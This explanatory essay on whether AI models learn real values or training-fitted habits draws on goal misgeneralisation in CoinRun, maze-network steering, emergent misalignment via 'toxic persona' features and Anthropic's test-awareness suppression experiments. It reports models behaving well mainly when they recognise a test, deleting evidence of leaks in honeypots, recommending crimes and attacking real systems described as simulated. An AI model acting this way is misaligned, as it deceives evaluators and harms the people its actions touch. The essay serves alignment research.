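Although the incident is well documented, Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an outside investigation.

A known incident gives investigators a large advantage. They know which model misbehaved, on which prompt and at which step, so they can rerun that step with one thing changed. They need to explain only what happened there, and even a tool that raises many false alarms can suggest an idea worth testing. Someone trying to rule out an unknown incident has no transcript to rerun and must first guess the circumstances in which the model would misbehave. Before July, for example, nobody at Anthropic had thought to test a model on an impossible exercise with a real internet connection.

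## Telling a learned value from a habit that fits the training situations

The audits of Claude Mythos 5 missed its worst behaviour because nobody had tested a situation like the one that triggered it. Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations depends on what produces it. A model may have an internalised value, a disposition to favour some outcome that guides its behaviour across situations, including ones unlike training. Or it may follow an in-distribution heuristic, a rule that produces the right behaviour in situations like those in training but may fail elsewhere. One assistant might tell the truth because it favours users having accurate beliefs, and another because it has learned to avoid false statements of the kinds that graders check. If graders checked every statement during training, the two assistants would have the same record of truthfulness.

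### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same points.

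The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

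A success rate can make a habit look like a learned value. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept moving right after missing a coin, and it may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. An agent that always ran right would still pick up about half of those coins by accident, so it would miss the reward in only about 1 training level in 100. Even that small loss changed what the agent learned. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

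This remedy works only if the developers know which cues coincide. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the developers might not have noticed the ambiguity.

### Preferences and ways of choosing

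Moving the coin distinguishes two agents that behave differently in at least one level. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that no number of new levels can remove. They write an agent's behaviour as

π = p(R)

Here R is the reward function, which gives how much the agent favours each action in each situation. The planner p is the agent's way of turning those preferences into actions, including any mistakes it makes. The policy π lists what the agent does in every situation, and it is the only one of the three that an observer can see. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. The CoinRun agent's dash to the right, for example, fits all of these accounts:

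| What the agent favours | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Being as far right as possible | It picks good moves |
| The coin | It picks good moves but always assumes the coin is at the right-hand end |
| Being as far left as possible | It always picks the worst move by its own standard |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that makes it run right |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account that fits doesn't rule out the last two, contrived as they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the account. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any account of its preferences and planning also determines its behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than that. The account in which the agent favours nothing is close to this minimum, because it needs only the same 1,000 bits and a few more to set every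 reward to zero. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also adds only a few bits, for two minus signs.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more informally that a sensible account is longer than the contrived ones because it has to record which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which the behaviour alone doesn't show.

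The argument was about human preferences, but it applies to any agent. An observer can choose between competing accounts of an agent's preferences only by adding normative assumptions, such as the assumption that agents usually do what they prefer. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what somebody wants.

### What access to internals adds

The accounts in the table make the same predictions for every level of the game, but different predictions about what would happen if somebody changed the agent. If it favours the coin and wrongly assumes that the coin is on the right, correcting that assumption should send it to the coin. If it favours the right-hand side, the same correction should make no difference. Researchers can test this by editing the agent's activations, but not by only watching it play. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to having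 two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Someone who insists that the agent follows a fixed rule can extend the rule to cover the result of each edit to those internals. Having to keep extending the rule is a good reason to prefer another explanation, but it doesn't prove the rule wrong.

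Researchers can also misread a model's internals if they rely on a component's official purpose. The CoinRun agent includes a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the training of the part that chooses actions, so it is the obvious place to look for the agent's values. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. An agent acting on these estimates should have stayed there, but this one went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

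Whether to call something a "value" or a "heuristic" is partly a choice of description. We can say that a thermostat favours a room temperature of 20 degrees, or that it contains a switch that closes when a strip of metal bends, and both statements are true. Williams and colleagues argue that a complex system has no single correct breakdown into parts, and that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

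Langosco and colleagues made this choice explicit in a small grid world by comparing how probable a path would be for an agent trying to reach some square and for a "device" that follows a rule without a goal. When a policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training, its path was about 8 million times (e^15.9) as probable for the agent as for the device. A policy that got stuck in unfamiliar places had only a 7% probability of being goal-seeking. The result depends on the list of possible goals, which here was every square the agent could reach. They acknowledge that for anything more complex, a useful list is hard to write and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

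Calling something a value is therefore most useful when it allows better predictions than a list of cues. Suppose researchers suspect that an assistant disfavours destroying other people's work. Three findings would support this:

1. The same internal representation is active when the assistant declines to delete a colleague's files, overwrite a shared calendar or throw out a laboratory's samples. If each case depended on a different representation, separate habits would be more likely.
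2. Weakening that representation makes destructive actions more common in all three settings, strengthening it makes them rarer, and random changes of the same size do neither.
3. The researchers correctly predict what the assistant will do in situations unlike those they used to find the representation. Some of these should set the suspected value against familiar cues, for example by having a polite user give a plausible reason for deleting someone else's backups.

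A broad enough heuristic could produce all three findings, but by then it would do much of what people want from a value.

### A maze-solving network with a movable goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited the goal of a network that Langosco's team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

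The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removed more than a third of the errors. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it shouldn't matter to an agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it. The mouse's behavior looks more like a response to seeing cheese nearby.

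About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, each a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with something else that affects the route.

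The team then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze that the activation corresponded to. A network that had only memorised routes wouldn't do this. The later layers must treat that place as a destination and compute a route to it, which is what we would expect if the network represents a goal.

The control was only partial. It was hard to steer the mouse to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track it too. Mini and colleagues also calculated the direction in which the activations shift when a maze contains cheese. Subtracting this direction made the mouse seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar direction associated with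 the top-right corner made the mouse seek the corner more, but subtracting it had no effect. If each direction simply set the strength of a preference, both changes should have had an effect.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The network may want cheese, but less when the cheese is far away, or it may have a habit of approaching nearby cheese. The results fit both descriptions about equally well, although the effect of straight-line distance favours the habit. All the experiments took place in mazes, so they can't show whether the same representation would guide behaviour in a different kind of task.

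### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can be almost perfect on its training task without learning the principle people would use to explain the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The model predicted positions in solar systems it hadn't seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

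To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further on related tasks and looked at how it generalised. In one, it had to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this a simple calculation from the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

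This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's rules for elliptical orbits would have been enough to predict their paths without Newton's law. A light planet's mass also hardly affects its path, so the training data contained little information about that mass, and the model had little chance to learn the full law. But this supports the broader point, because training on a task teaches a model only what the task requires.

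Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model that relies on the board should treat them alike in any new task that depends only on the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, while an untrained one given the same small tasks scored 0.708. In a separate test, a trained model often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board still had the right set of legal moves, so the model had often recovered only enough of the board to predict the next move.

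An assistant could likewise learn only as much about what people want as it needs to write replies that graders approve. Probing its activations might not reveal this, since several representations can be read from the same activations. Vafa and colleagues instead test what the model uses when it learns a new task. A poor result shows only that the model didn't use the board or the physical state for these new tasks, and it might still use them for others.

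### Personas behind broad misalignment

A small amount of further training sometimes changes a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

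A habit of giving bad car advice wouldn't explain this. The researchers looked for what had changed by comparing SAE features before and after the training:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each, looking for features that made its answers malicious.
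3. They kept the ten strongest and tested whether subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the texts on which these ten features fired most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which the team named "toxic persona", fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on different subjects. Several other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it, along with everything else they tend to say.

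This is better evidence for a broad disposition than anything in the maze experiments, because one feature is involved across different subjects and changing it in either direction has the expected effect. Later work has strengthened both findings. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before any misaligned training and compared them with matched random controls, which makes it less likely that the directions merely describe the result of the training.

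The evidence from advance predictions is more mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the team had chosen the feature partly because it rose in many of those same models, which makes the separation weaker evidence. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature rose with only 5% bad data, although misalignment didn't appear in the tests until the share was 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise might be a warning that more bad data would cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data were already dangerous, because they scored 0% on the misalignment test.

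"Toxic persona" is too simple a label for what the models learned. Different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. The disposition was also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code. If a model's good character is equally easy to reverse, developers can't assume that it will survive further training.

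Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy. They already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it at will and were comparing the model before and after short, narrow training. The misalignment also appeared mostly in what the model said. A character that recommends robbing banks won't necessarily pursue a harmful plan over a long task, and these experiments didn't test whether it would.

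### Does good conduct depend on recognising a test?

For current models, the closest equivalent to moving the coin is suppressing test awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those tests can't show whether it has learned to behave well in general or only when tested. Researchers can try to find out by weakening the recognition and rerunning the test.

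Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the most detailed experiment of this kind. The 8% rate of misaligned behaviour mentioned earlier was its result for only the most effective directions, on one set of prompts. The researchers tested 14 directions, subtracting one at a time at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

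The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model's emails show that it has been leaking company techniques to students and will soon be able to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The researchers also ran smaller tests of research sabotage and financial crime, and compared the results with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Replies that mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, highest after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
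|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Every direction made the model mention testing less often in the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions. Most rates of misaligned actions were zero or between 1% and 5%. With 100 prompts, a true rate of 3% would give no misaligned actions about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the smallest increases are weak evidence on their own. The largest is harder to dismiss, because subtracting ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions.

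Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. If it depended on nothing else, suppressing that recognition should have brought back something like the older model's behaviour, but in the sabotage test the rate stayed far below the older model's 40%. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression, and in some cases its rate rose above Sonnet 4's. The company takes this as a sign that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi's blog post on the system card, adds that the model improved even in situations identical to ones it could meet in real use, where it had no way of knowing it was in a test.

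The measured rate could be too high or too low. It would be too low if the model still recognised some tests without mentioning them. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, the normal model refused to delete the files and didn't mention testing. It deleted them when the researchers subtracted a testing direction, which suggests that the normal model refused partly because it recognised the test.

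The rate would be too high if the directions also carried something about ethics, or if subtracting them weakened the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the files, it skipped the deliberation that usually comes before such an action. The random features only partly control for this, since a random feature probably has little to do with ethics or careful thought. They also matched the SAE features in strength, but not the four directions from sentence pairs. Subtracting directions for deliberation or caution would provide a useful comparison.

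Suppression again made bad behaviour more common in a separate set of longer conversations, where an AI auditor tried to elicit it. When the model misbehaved, it mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing a harmful goal unprompted. In one conversation, it used personal data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy. The model could still identify the violation but no longer avoided it, so a probe for whether it recognises violations would miss the change.

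A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated while attacking them. A model might take more care when it thinks its ethics are being tested and less when it thinks the task is only an exercise. Suppressing both ideas at once could make it safer in some situations and more dangerous in others, so researchers would need to predict the effect for each kind of situation and then check it.

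The question is more pressing for later models. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the scenarios. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, readings of the model's activations suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it privately considered that it might be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

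Suppression experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms to deliberately act differently in evaluations. Researchers can then suppress such a model's recognition that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour matches what they trained it to do in real use. If suppression removes only part of the difference between test and real-use behaviour, the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 may also be too low.
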